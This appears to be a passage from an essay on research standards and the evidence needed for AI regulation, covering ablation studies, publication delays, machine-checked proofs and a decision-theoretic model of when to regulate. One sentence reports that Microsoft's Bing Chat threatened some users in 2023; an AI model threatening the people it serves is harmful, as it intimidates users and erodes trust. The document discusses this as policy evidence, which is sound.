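Lipton and Steinhardt accept that publishing quickly was probably right in at least one case. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network in a contest to label photographs from ImageNet. The network's five best guesses missed the right label 15.3 percent of the time, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up. Their paper combined several techniques without ablation studies to test which ones mattered, and other researchers later found several of them unnecessary. Because the result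 was important and the experiments were expensive, Lipton and Steinhardt think waiting for ablations was "perhaps not worth the cost to the community".

Training the network took five to six days on two graphics cards. Removing five components one at a time and retraining after each removal would have taken about a month on the same equipment. A month is not long, but these ablations could not have changed the main claim that the network made far fewer errors than its rivals. They would have been of almost no use to a reader deciding whether to take neural networks seriously, though more useful to someone who wanted to copy the design.

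They might also have been misleading. Krizhevsky and colleagues did report how much the error fell with one technique, which rescaled signals inside the network, so Lipton and Steinhardt's description is slightly too harsh. Two years later, Karen Simonyan and Andrew Zisserman found that the same technique did not help in their deeper network.

The argument for skipping ablations does not apply to control groups, because an uplift study without one cannot support its main claim, however urgent the subject is.

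### A few extra days

Lipton and Steinhardt reply that their standards often require "only a few extra days of experiments and more careful writing". They treat the standards as strong recommendations and would rather see a good idea published in breach of them than not published. They add that careful experiments, such as studies of how best to search for a network's settings, helped produce deep learning's success.

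They do not give data on how long the fixes take, but it clearly depends on the fix. The costs below are rough estimates.

| Precaution | Extra cost | Mistake it helps readers avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Stating the model version and test date | Minutes | Taking an old model's failure for a current one |
| Reporting a margin of error | Hours | Taking a chance difference for a real one |
| Ablation study | One more training run per component | Crediting the wrong component |
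| Control group in a human trial | About twice as many participants | Taking total performance for uplift |
| Laboratory work instead of written plans | Months | Taking a good plan for practical ability |

As the audits of test dates and benchmark scores found, researchers often omit even the cheapest precautions. The need for speed cannot explain that.

Reducing a margin of error is more expensive than reporting it. A score of 65 percent on GPQA's 448 questions has a margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points either way. Halving that margin would take four times as many questions, and experts would have to write the additional ones.

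Repeated testing also raises computing costs. In 2025 Sayash Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 testing nine models on nine benchmarks for AI agents, or a little under $2 per attempt at a task. Making every attempt five times would have cost about $200,000, which a leading AI company could easily afford but many university groups could not. A strict rule on repeated testing could therefore make companies the main source of acceptable evidence about their own products. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams suggest that governments give researchers access to public computing centers for this purpose, which would reduce the problem.

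Trials with people cost even more. If all 153 participants in Active Site's laboratory trial had attended every session, they would have spent a total of nearly 24,000 hours there. At a hypothetical $20 an hour, their pay alone would have been about $480,000, half of it for the control group. Such a trial makes sense for a question as serious as biological weapons, but a journal that required one for every claim about what chatbots can teach people would receive very few papers.

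### Slow review in economics

Lipton and Steinhardt cite economics, where publishing a single paper can take years, as an example of standards that waste resources. In *The Slowdown of the Economics Publishing Process*, Ellison (2002) found that leading journals typically accepted papers within six to nine months in the early 1970s but took about two years by the end of the 1990s. Slower refereeing accounted for part of the change, but the largest part came from journals asking for more and bigger revisions.

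Ellison had trouble explaining the slowdown. Longer papers with more authors might account for a couple of months, and fiercer competition for space in the top journals for three or four more. Most of the slowdown remained unexplained, and editors did not seem to have intended it. Ellison suggests that economists' ideas of what a finished paper should look like may have gradually changed. If so, the two years are a poor measure of how much time rigor takes, because nobody chose the delay to get more reliable results.

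The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* reversed the trend toward slower publication. Its average time from submission to acceptance rose from 3.6 months in 1960 to 22 in 1990. New editors took over in 1991, and by 1997 the average had fallen to 11.6 months, although authors were revising their papers slightly more often than before. The editors had sped up first decisions and approved many revisions without sending them back to referees.

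Hadavand, Hamermesh and Wilson (2022), in *Publishing Economics*, found that papers published in leading economics journals in 2012 and 2013 took more than two years on average to be accepted. The average was slightly over a year at three journals in political science and psychology, and six months at *Nature* and another general science journal. The situation had barely changed by 2020. Authors caused much of the delay. In the slowest tenth of papers at three of the economics journals, authors spent 26 months on revisions, while editors and referees took 18 months.

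It is hard to tell whether the extra work improved the papers. Papers that went through an additional round of revision later received somewhat more citations, but among papers with the same number of rounds, those whose authors took longer received fewer, perhaps because weaker papers needed more time. Citations also measure attention rather than accuracy, and Reinhart and Rogoff's flawed debt paper received plenty of attention. That paper appeared in an issue of conference papers that did not go through the journal's normal review, so slow review did not protect policymakers even in economics, the field best known for it.

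Since 2007, the economics journal *Economic Inquiry* has let authors choose a faster review track, on which editors accept or reject a paper without requesting major revisions. Hadavand and colleagues report that editors accepted about 16 percent of papers on this track and 15 percent on the ordinary one. The slowest tenth of accepted papers took at least 7.5 months on the faster track and at least 17 months on the ordinary one.

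AI conferences decide on papers within a few months, usually after one round of review. According to Lipton and Steinhardt, reviewers may accept a flawed paper with strong results because rejecting it doesn't guarantee that anyone will fix the flaws before the next conference. These conferences could add a round of corrections and still be much faster than economics journals.

### Unusual ideas

There is less evidence on whether strict review blocks original work. An economist quoted by Hadavand and colleagues joked that in economics, James Watson and Francis Crick's paper on the structure of DNA would have been 70 pages and taken three years to publish. The actual paper was one page and came out within weeks. But neither Ellison nor Hadavand and colleagues counted the good ideas that referees rejected or researchers never submitted, which are hard to count because most leave no record.

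An AI researcher whose strange idea fails review can still post it as a preprint, so strict conferences mainly withhold prestige. That could still discourage a student who needs publications to get a job. Stricter conferences would also give officials only limited protection from flawed research, because people already cite many preprints in their comments to American agencies.

### What racing costs in structural biology

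The argument for speed assumes that later researchers will easily fix the mistakes. Hill and Stein (2025) could test this in *Race to the Bottom* because structural biologists deposit their protein structures in a shared database, which scores each structure on how well it fits the experimental data. Hill and Stein estimated each project's scientific potential from what researchers knew before starting, such as the number of existing papers on the protein.

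Projects on proteins near the top of the range of importance were 60 percent more likely to involve a race between teams than those near the bottom. Researchers finished them more than two months sooner, and the quality of the work was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. The relationship between importance and quality was weaker among publicly funded groups whose job was to cover many proteins rather than publish first, which suggests that racing explains at least part of the lower quality. Important proteins might also be harder to study. In a survey experiment covering several sciences, researchers said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks on a project they believed was highly competitive.

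Later teams recovered most of the lost quality, as defenders of fast research would expect. But improving a structure usually required a new experiment, which cost around $120,000. Hill and Stein put the total cost since 1971 at $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion, or $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion with a wider range of cost assumptions. They conclude that it would have been cheaper for the first team to slow down. A full comparison would also count what other scientists gained from having a rough structure two months earlier.

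Much AI research is easier to repeat than structural biology, since another team can often rerun the code. Trials with human participants are harder to repeat, because a trial without a control group usually has to start again. Officials are also most likely to hear about the most important projects, which were the most rushed in Hill and Stein's structural biology data.

### Preregistration

Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams want AI conferences to require preregistration, but they acknowledge that it can lengthen projects and add stress. They cite a 2022 survey by Alexandra Sarafoglou and colleagues of 355 researchers, 299 of whom had preregistered a study. Most of those who had preregistered thought the benefits outweighed the drawbacks, but most of those who had not did not think so.

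Researchers who have tried preregistration may be better judges of it than those who have not. But people who expected to dislike it had less reason to try it, so requiring it of everyone might be less popular. The survey asked for opinions and did not measure how many weeks preregistration added. A universal requirement would also suit AI research badly, because many researchers are exploring what a new system does and have no prediction to record. Preregistration makes more sense for studies that test a specific claim, as Active Site's trial did.

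### A trial that was out of date on publication

The worst effect of slow research in a fast-moving field is that results can be out of date by the time they are published. Active Site's trial found no clear benefit from AI on its main measure, but newer models had superseded the ones it tested by the time the paper came out.

The models were already going out of date during the laboratory sessions, so quicker writing and review would not have solved this. The researchers could have saved time by grading written plans, but that would have repeated the main weakness of the earlier studies. They could also have used fewer participants, but the trial was already too small to settle the question.

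The trial stayed useful for longer because Rodriguez and colleagues could reanalyse its careful records with 2026 models in mind. Researchers could shorten the next delay by keeping the tasks, laboratory and registered plan ready for new models. They might also reuse the results of the internet-only group, although new participants could differ from the old ones in ability or motivation.

### 722 manuscripts and three withdrawals

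On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. The company withdrew three of them the next day, as Retraction Watch described in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used.

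According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computation as three hours of "thinking" by ChatGPT Pro. Human review would have taken much longer, almost 14 years of work in total if an expert needed a week for each manuscript. By publishing first, OpenAI let mathematicians start with the results they cared about, and it set up a procedure for revisions. The three withdrawals were 0.4 percent of the total, but this is not an error rate because it reflects only one day of checking.

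Fast release worked well here because a proof contains nearly everything a reader needs to check it. OpenAI could also tell which other manuscripts depended on the error, and hardly anyone had time to build on them. Empirical studies of AI are often harder to check. In May 2025 a Springer Nature journal published a paper reporting that ChatGPT greatly improved students' learning. The publisher later retracted it over doubts about its reliability, but other authors had already cited it hundreds of times, according to Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning*.

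Reviewing papers before publication does not necessarily make correction faster. Science Chronicle (2025) reports that among retracted research on COVID-19, the median time to retraction was 29 days for preprints and 139 days for journal articles. These figures exclude flawed papers that were never retracted. Withdrawing a preprint may also be easier than retracting a journal article, since the journal has already vouched for the article.

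For policy, a correction also has to reach the people who used the original claim, and Google's correction of the five-car estimate was slow to reach them. OpenAI could withdraw a manuscript overnight, but a legislature that has passed a law because of a faulty study has to pass another law to undo it. Releasing work quickly and correcting it quickly is therefore a better rule for papers that other researchers will read first than for studies that researchers send straight to legislators.

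Standards other than correctness were also at issue. In August 2026 some mathematicians accused OpenAI of research misconduct over earlier results. The company replied that it was "meeting the same standards generally expected of human mathematicians" (Scientific American, 2026, *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*). For the October release it consulted an independent advisory group, published rules for citing the manuscripts, and promised better citations and explanations in future. Mathematicians advising the company called the release "the beginning, not the completion" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI maths release*).

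### Whether machine checking makes rigor cheap

In a formal proof, every step follows from the foundations of mathematics by basic rules of logic. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that a person could in theory check all the steps by hand, but there are so many that mathematicians generally use a computer. Lean is a popular program for this. About 45 percent of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn manuscripts did.

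AI has made formal proofs much less work to write. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) describes taking about ten hours of classes and probably being the worst student, but learning enough to check later that AI-written code stated the right theorems. In early 2026, Taylor and a colleague used AI to formalize two of their papers within a month.

Taylor also responds to the worry about originality. A long paper in Taylor's field may have five or six largely separate parts that must all fit together at the end. Once the computer has verified one part, the researchers can take bigger risks with the others. In this case a stricter standard gives them more freedom to experiment, but only because checking now takes little effort.

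A person still has to confirm that the code states the intended theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates this with a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so the two-line version is false, because a, b and c could all be zero. Lean would reject any proof of this version, but it would accept a proof of a true statement weaker than the one in the paper. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

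Very large proofs also take a lot of computing power to check. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 13 million lines long, and the mathematician who checked it ran out of computer memory and had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports a large effort to formalize mathematics but warns that a rushed one would at best waste resources and would more likely do lasting damage.

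Few studies used in AI policy consist of theorems, so the proof checker Lean would rarely help. The closest equivalents are programs that rerun a paper's code or look for mistakes in its text, such as Bianchi and colleagues' checker. But no program can add a control group that a study lacked, and someone still has to judge whether a test measures what a law is about. That judgment resembles checking that Lean code states the intended theorem, except that terms such as "bias" and "dangerous capability" have no agreed definition to check against.

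### Separate researchers for creating and checking

Lipton and Steinhardt partly agree with the point about specialization, since they want more surveys that revisit earlier work and remove exaggerated claims, but they don't answer it separately. Many of the best corrections came from specialists in checking. Kapoor and Narayanan, for example, didn't need a new method for predicting civil wars to show that the old papers contained data leakage.

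But checkers need access to the original researchers' materials. Kapoor and Narayanan could examine only papers whose code and data were available, and Quality Control Systems Corp. had to sue for NHTSA's records. Even if others do the checking, then, authors still have to share their materials, although they could be spared some of the more expensive tests. Someone also has to pay the checkers, who may get less credit than the people whose work they correct.

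### Standards for every paper or only for policy

Most AI papers never influence a law, so higher standards could take far less work if they applied only to the papers that do. Suppose researchers publish 10,000 papers a year and officials use 100 of them. Adding three days of work to every paper would take 30,000 days. Adding 30 days to each of the 100 would take only 3,000, and those papers would receive ten times as much extra scrutiny.

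Researchers often don't know in advance whether officials will use their work. If an agency checks a paper only when it wants to cite it, the agency may find that a control group is missing, but it will be too late to add one. Precautions that take little work therefore make sense for every paper, including reporting the test date and a margin of error and, where privacy allows, sharing the code and data. More demanding precautions, such as an independent reanalysis or a larger trial, are easier to justify once a study is likely to affect a decision. Researchers who plan to brief legislators know from the start that their study is likely to have that effect, and could reasonably meet the higher standard before the briefing.

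Officials can also misuse a special standard for policy research to exclude findings they dislike. In January 2021 the US Environmental Protection Agency adopted a rule that gave more weight to certain health studies if outsiders could get the underlying data. Supporters said the rule was about transparency, but health researchers objected that it would sideline sound studies that relied on confidential medical records. A federal court struck it down within weeks. Uplift trials raise a similar problem, since their full records may contain information that would help an attacker. An independent reviewer with confidential access could check such a study without anyone publishing the dangerous details. To apply the standard fairly, an agency would have to require the same review whether a study's findings supported regulation or weighed against it.

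## How much evidence to require before regulating

If legislators wait for better studies, people remain exposed to any real harm in the meantime, but acting sooner may produce a rule that does more harm than good. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma". AI systems change quickly, while researchers need time to collect and assess evidence about their effects. Governments commissioned the report after a 2023 summit on AI safety. Its more than 100 contributors deliberately make no policy recommendations, so they leave open how much evidence is enough.

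In 2025 several AI companies released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, although nobody had shown that they would. Requiring safeguards whenever harm cannot be ruled out may be sensible for one very severe risk, but a government that did this for every use of AI would have to restrict nearly all of them, because nobody can rule out every harm.

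### The dispute over evidence-based policy

Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued in 2024 that risks "should meet a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal policy". In a fuller 2025 statement, a slightly larger group asked officials to focus on marginal risk. They also asked governments to gather evidence faster by encouraging tests before release, requiring companies to disclose more, monitoring harm after release and protecting outside researchers who test models in good faith.

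Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) responded to the 2024 version in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They worry that requiring a lot of evidence before regulating makes that evidence harder to gather. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how developers go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a required nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that ignorance can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because process rules cost less and can reduce the ignorance.

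Casper and colleagues also argue from history. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress that it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called the science of global warming too uncertain to justify drastic action. Casper and colleagues print both statements, without names, beside a 2024 letter from members of Congress opposing California's SB 1047, and invite readers to guess which is which.

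Strikingly similar wording doesn't mean that the evidence was similar. The US Surgeon General had concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, so the doctor was asking Congress to ignore strong evidence. The tobacco case shows that an industry can keep demanding proof that already exists, but it is a poor guide to what governments should do when the evidence is weak. Casper and colleagues chose cases in which the alarm turned out to be justified, and a list of false alarms would support requiring more evidence.

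Their argument about who produces the evidence is stronger. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. If companies hold most of the information about failures, a lack of published evidence is weak evidence that failures aren't happening. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) makes the same case for a general audience but notes a limit to the comparison with tobacco. Some leaders of AI companies emphasize the dangers of their own products, possibly because they hope to influence the rules.

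Other critics stress the drawbacks of regulation. Thierer, Castillo O'Sullivan and Russell (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy*, recommended "permissionless innovation", under which governments allow a new technology unless someone makes a compelling case that it will seriously harm society. They pointed to the light regulation of the early internet in the United States and expected that governments could deal with most problems as they arose. Dealing with problems as they arise works for harms that people can repair afterwards.

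Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, cite nuclear power as a warning against heavy regulation. They argue that regulation made it too expensive to compete and that, as a result, air pollution from other fuels has probably killed hundreds of thousands of people, though they don't show how they reached that figure. They also reject the view that governments should do nothing, observing that hardly anyone would let private individuals buy nuclear weapons. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) notes that regulation can also have economic benefits, since it can make markets more predictable and so encourage long-term investment.

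The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Bommasani's group acknowledges that the tobacco industry exploited uncertainty, and Casper and colleagues do not ask for bans based on speculation. They mainly differ over whether calls for strong evidence will delay rules that impose little burden along with those that impose a lot. Neither side says how much evidence a particular rule should require, which depends on the harm a mistaken rule would do and the harm that would follow from failing to adopt a needed one.

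### Comparing the two losses

Let C be the loss from a needless rule, including compliance costs and useful products that nobody makes because of it. Let H be the harm that a missing rule would have prevented. Let p be the probability that the harm is real.

If the government regulates, it makes a mistake only when the harm is not real, so its expected loss is (1 − p) × C. If it does not regulate, its expected loss is p × H. Regulating is better when

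p × H > (1 − p) × C.

Adding p × C to both sides gives p × (C + H) > C, so the government should regulate when

p > C / (C + H).

The right-hand side is the evidentiary bar, expressed as a probability of harm. With C = 2 and H = 18, it is 2/20, or 0.10. The units don't matter, because the bar depends only on the ratio of the two losses. If a missing rule would do nine times as much damage as a needless one, a 10 percent chance of harm is enough to justify regulating.

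H covers only the harm the rule would prevent. If the rule would prevent only half of the total harm, H falls to 9 and the bar rises to 2/11, or about 0.18. Critics who say a rule will not work are therefore asking for a higher bar, even if they accept everything researchers say about the danger.

Researchers cannot determine C and H by themselves, because someone has to decide how to weigh a delayed medical tool against a wrongful arrest. People with different values will set different thresholds even when they have the same evidence.

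### What a flawed study does to the decision

Suppose that before any study, officials put the probability of harm at 0.05. That is below the threshold of 0.10, so they should not regulate. A study then reports harm. Studies of this kind detect real harm 90 percent of the time, and the authors claim that when there is no harm, such studies report it only 5 percent of the time.

Suppose researchers ran such a study on each of 2,000 AI products, of which 5 percent, or 100, are harmful. They would flag 90 of the harmful products and 95 of the 1,900 harmless ones, so the probability that a flagged product is harmful would be 90/185, or 0.49. That is far above the bar, so the government should regulate the flagged products, even though about half of them are harmless. So many of the flags are wrong, despite a false-alarm rate of only 5 percent, because most of the products tested are harmless.

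If the method is flawed and the real false-alarm rate is 50 percent, researchers would flag the same 90 harmful products along with 950 harmless ones. The probability that a flagged product is harmful would be 90 in 1,040, or 0.087. The government should not regulate in that case, but an official who believed the reported false-alarm rate would regulate anyway.

For a single product this mistake is fairly cheap, because 0.087 is close to the bar. Regulating has an expected loss of 1.83, compared with 1.56 for not regulating. Over all 2,000 products the losses add up:

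| Policy | Needless rules | Missing rules | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never regulate | 0 | 100 | 1,800 |
| Regulate after every alarm from a flawed study | 950 | 10 | 2,080 |
| Regulate after every alarm from a sound study | 95 | 10 | 370 |

In this example, a government that trusted flawed studies would do worse than one that ignored research altogether.

Some studies, such as the MIT chatbot study, are even less informative. If a study is equally likely to report added risk whether or not it exists, its findings leave the probability of added risk at 0.05.

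Several flawed studies can together justify a rule. If a second study with a 50 percent false-alarm rate also reported harm, the probability of harm would rise from 0.087 to 0.146, which is above the threshold for regulating. This calculation assumes that the two studies' errors are independent. If both studies lack a control group, then when one is wrong, the other is likely to be wrong too. Two citations of the same company's opinion count as one piece of evidence.

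Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, criticizes the usual way of setting error rates. Medical researchers normally design trials with a 5 percent chance of a false positive and a 10 to 20 percent chance of a false negative. Manski points out that these numbers have no basis in statistical theory and don't reflect how much harm each kind of mistake does. The philosopher Heather Douglas had applied the same idea to regulation in 2000, using studies of whether dioxins harm animals. Too many false positives would lead governments to regulate the chemicals too strictly, and too many false negatives would lead to too little regulation.

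### A second study and the cost of waiting

After the flawed study, the probability of harm is 0.087 and the best choice is not to regulate, which has an expected loss of 1.56. Suppose officials can order a sound second study, which detects 90 percent of real harms and has a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. They should regulate if it finds harm, which raises the probability to 0.63, but not if it finds none, which lowers the probability to 0.01.

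The study might still miss a real harm, which adds 0.087 × 0.10 × 18, or 0.16, to the expected loss. It might also raise a false alarm, which adds 0.913 × 0.05 × 2, or 0.09. The total is 0.25, so the study cuts the expected loss by 1.31, which is its value of information. If each unit stood for $100 million, the study would be worth up to $131 million, enough to pay for many trials the size of Active Site's.

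These figures assume that the study takes no time. If a quarter of the harm occurred before the results arrived, the expected loss would be about 0.60 and the study would save 0.96. If half of it did, the study would save 0.61. The study would be worth doing as long as less than about 93 percent of the harm occurred before the results arrived.

That limit is so high because the government would not have regulated without the study, so waiting for it does not leave anyone less protected. When the evidence already favors a rule, waiting delays the protection that rule would provide. A request for more research can therefore be reasonable or harmful, depending on how strong the existing evidence is.

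### How the answer changes with the size of the harm

Keeping C at 2 and changing H gives different answers from the same studies:

| H | Evidentiary bar | No study (0.05) | Alarm from the flawed study (0.087) | Alarm from the sound study (0.49) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | No rule | No rule | No rule |
| 18 | 0.10 | No rule | No rule | Regulate |
| 30 | 0.06 | No rule | Regulate | Regulate |
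| 100 | 0.02 | Regulate | Regulate | Regulate |

When the two losses are equal, even the sound study is not quite enough to justify regulating. When H is 30, the flawed study is enough, although officials who know about the flaw should be much less confident than its authors. The answer changes at an H of about 21, not far above the original 18, so people who agree about every fact in the study could easily disagree about whether to act on it.

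When H is 30, officials also have to choose between regulating at once and waiting for the second study. Waiting is better only if less than about 63 percent of the harm would occur before the results arrive.

Flawed research can also make a rule too lax. With H at 100, the government should regulate before seeing any study. If the sound study then finds no harm, the probability of harm drops to about 0.006, below the 0.02 threshold for regulating, and the government should repeal the rule. If the study was instead so small that it had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a real harm, a figure taken from Active Site's laboratory trial, the probability drops only to 0.034 and the rule should stay. An official who took "no significant effect" to mean "no effect" would mistakenly repeal it.

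### When nobody can agree on a probability

Often the evidence supports only a range of probabilities, a problem economists call partial identification. NHTSA, for example, could not have fixed its Autosteer estimate by collecting more records with the same gaps in mileage. Manski wants researchers to report the whole range instead of making a convenient assumption to get a single number.

Manski favors a method called minimax regret in such cases. Regret is the difference between the loss from the chosen policy and the loss from the policy that would have been best. The government works out the largest regret each policy could cause and picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest. If officials know nothing about the probability, a needless rule could cause a regret of 2 and a missing rule a regret of 18, so they should regulate.

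If experts put the probability somewhere between 1 and 15 percent, the government should not regulate, because regulating has the larger maximum regret, measured as the difference in expected loss. That maximum is 1.80 for regulating, if the true probability is 1 percent, and 1.00 for not regulating, if it is 15 percent. If the range were 1 to 25 percent, the regret from not regulating could reach 3.00, and the government should regulate.

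In both cases officials would reach the same answer by comparing the midpoint of the range, 8 percent or 13 percent, with the 10 percent bar. *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) derives a similar midpoint result for a choice between an existing policy and a new one. Depending only on the midpoint makes the method easy to use but also easy to manipulate. A single expert who insists on 60 percent would move the midpoint of the first range from 8 to about 30 percent, even if all the others thought the figure absurd.

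*Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) discusses a stranger weakness of the method, which is that adding an option nobody would choose can change which of the others is best. Suppose that having no rule causes no loss if a technology is harmless and a loss of 10 if it is harmful, while a ban causes losses of 7 and 2. The largest regret is 8 without a rule and 7 with the ban, so the government should choose the ban. Now add a subsidy that would produce a gain of 2 if the technology is harmless and a loss of 30 if it is harmful. The government rejects the subsidy because its regret could reach 28. But the lost chance of a gain raises the ban's largest regret to 9, while the largest regret without a rule stays at 8, so having no rule becomes the best choice. A lobbyist could exploit this by adding bad options to the list.

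Preparing for the worst case is simpler, but supporters and opponents of a regulation can both call it caution, because the result depends on which policy they regard as the unknown one. Someone who fears an unknown technology will want to restrict it. But if officials know how the existing policy performs and can't be sure about the new one, they will keep the existing policy, whatever the evidence.

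Minimax regret offers a sensible way to treat flawed studies. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) considers a study that may be biased by an unknown amount up to some limit. If the possible bias is small compared with the study's random error, officials should follow the result as though the study were sound. If the possible bias is larger, they should give the result less weight, and if it is severe, they should ignore the study. Applying this rule requires an estimate of how large the bias could be, and most legislators' offices lack the expertise to make one.

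Applying the rule in some cases and not others can reduce the largest regret further, according to *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022). With C at 2, H at 18 and the probability unknown, a government that applied the rule in 90 percent of cases would face a regret of at most 1.8, instead of 2. Choosing at random which companies must obey a law would seem unfair. But a government that is introducing a rule in stages anyway could randomize the order, which would give researchers a control group.

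### Irreversible harm and rules that are hard to repeal

A government may be able to correct a needless rule more easily than a missing one. A legislature can in principle repeal a law, but nobody can recall a model's weights after people have downloaded them.

Suppose that the whole loss of 18 would follow soon after a company released a dangerous model, while the cost of a needless rule would build up evenly over ten years, at 0.2 a year. The government could block the release for one year while researchers carried out the sound study, and then act on the result. At a probability of 0.087, the expected losses would be:

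- 1.56 if the company releases the model at once
- 1.83 if the government blocks it permanently
- 0.42 if the government blocks it for a year and then follows the study.

The one-year block is better than immediate release if the probability of harm is above about 2 percent, whereas the threshold for a permanent rule is 10 percent. Irreversible harm is therefore a good reason to act on weak evidence, as long as the rule really is temporary and someone does the study.

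Winter and Bullock doubt that governments change course so easily. They argue that regulatory systems are "much stickier" than people expect, and cite a 1992 US law on home taping that personal computers soon made obsolete. If the legislature never lifted the one-year block, even after a reassuring study, the expected loss would be the same 1.83 as for a permanent rule. This risk weakens the case for a temporary block, but in this example it would have to exceed about 81 percent before the block became worse than immediate release.

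An expiry date would help by ending the rule unless the legislature renews it, but the legislature might then fail to act in time when a study finds real harm. In the example, each additional 10 percentage points of risk that legislators fail to repeal a needless rule adds 0.14 to the expected loss, while the same increase in the risk that they fail to renew a needed rule adds 0.13. An expiry date is therefore only slightly safer here, and it would be more dangerous if H were larger. The rule also has to last long enough for the research to be finished. A six-month rule, for example, would have lapsed before legislators saw the results of Active Site's laboratory trial.

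Lost benefits can also be irreversible. A country that drives away an industry may not get it back, and deaths from a delayed treatment are as permanent as deaths from a bad product. Some advocates of precaution treat human extinction as an infinite loss. An infinite H would lower the bar for evidence to zero, so any possibility of extinction, however remote, would justify any rule that causes a finite loss. Winter and Bullock reply that AI might also prevent a catastrophe such as a pandemic, so by the same reasoning the loss from a needless restriction would be infinite too. The formula gives no answer when both losses are infinite.

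### When a weak rule is worse than none

A weak rule can reduce safety, though it may be a tempting compromise for a government that is unsure of the evidence. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) show this with a mathematical model in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, which the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published in July 2026. In the model, one company, the generalist, builds a general-purpose AI system, and another, the specialist, adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. Each can pay to make the product safer, and they share the revenue.

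In a simple case of the model, revenue equals the product's final level of safety. The companies split the revenue equally, and each pays the square of the amount of safety it adds. Without regulation, each adds 0.25, so the product's safety is 0.5 and each company earns a profit of about 0.19.

Now suppose the government requires the specialist to deliver a safety level of at least 0.4, which the product already exceeds. The generalist can then add nothing and rely on the specialist to meet the requirement, so safety falls to 0.4. The generalist's profit rises to 0.20, while the specialist's drops to 0.04, which is still enough for the specialist to take part.

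In this example, a requirement below 0.375 changes nothing, because the generalist earns more by continuing to invest. A requirement between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe. A requirement above 0.5 makes it safer, unless the requirement is so strict that the companies give up.

Regulating both companies works much better. If the generalist must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the specialist must raise it to 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. The companies could not have achieved this by agreement, because the specialist would have gained by cutting back after the generalist had invested in safety. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some companies ask for regulation.

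The backfiring effect occurs only if the rule applies to the specialist alone, the rule requires less than the companies already do, and the generalist was investing in safety beforehand. The model also assumes that customers pay more for safer products, and Laufer and colleagues have not tested the model on real companies. California's SB 53 doesn't meet the first condition, because it regulates the developers of large models. The model does not imply that every weak AI rule is counterproductive, though a legislator who read only the paper's title might conclude this. A 2026 forum post, *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations*, argues that light rules can slightly reduce the risk of human extinction, but it also relies on argument rather than data.

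The result matters most for legislators who prefer to regulate uses of AI rather than general-purpose models. Before setting a minimum standard for a hospital's software supplier, they could find out what suppliers and model developers already do. Evidence about the danger, however strong, can't justify a rule that would make the product less safe.

### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues list 15 goals for process rules. Governments could require developers to register their most advanced systems, assess the risks, bring in outside assessors, monitor what happens after release and report serious incidents. They could also protect whistleblowers and set up public institutes to study AI. By Casper and colleagues' count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 and partly adopted five, while the United Kingdom had adopted only one. Winter and Bullock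 recommend many of the same measures, along with legal definitions that agencies can update quickly, though they worry much more about overregulation.

This agreement suggests that process rules are the most promising compromise, but their value depends on the quality of the evidence they produce. In the worked example, a reporting rule that led to a sound second study would be worth up to 1.31, minus any loss from delay, but one that produced only reassuring paperwork would be worth nothing. Casper and colleagues describe their goals as "risk-agnostic", meaning that governments can adopt them without deciding which dangers are real. However, a report that doesn't address any particular danger may not help anyone decide how to respond to one.

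Casper and colleagues offer one reason to expect that a legal duty to document risks would produce better information. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down dangers, because the documents could be used against them in court. A legal duty would remove that excuse, and companies would have a reason to take the documents seriously if the public and the courts could read them. But companies might also respond by having lawyers write everything in vague language.

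Opponents object that the rules would be a burden. Casper and colleagues reply that the leading developers have already promised to do much of what the rules would require. That is a good answer for those companies, but it also means the rules would produce less new evidence from them. Smaller companies would have more to do. Opponents also fear that disclosure would lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded legislators, as evidence is supposed to do. Their answer is less convincing if the reports are misleading, since a flawed report can persuade legislators too.

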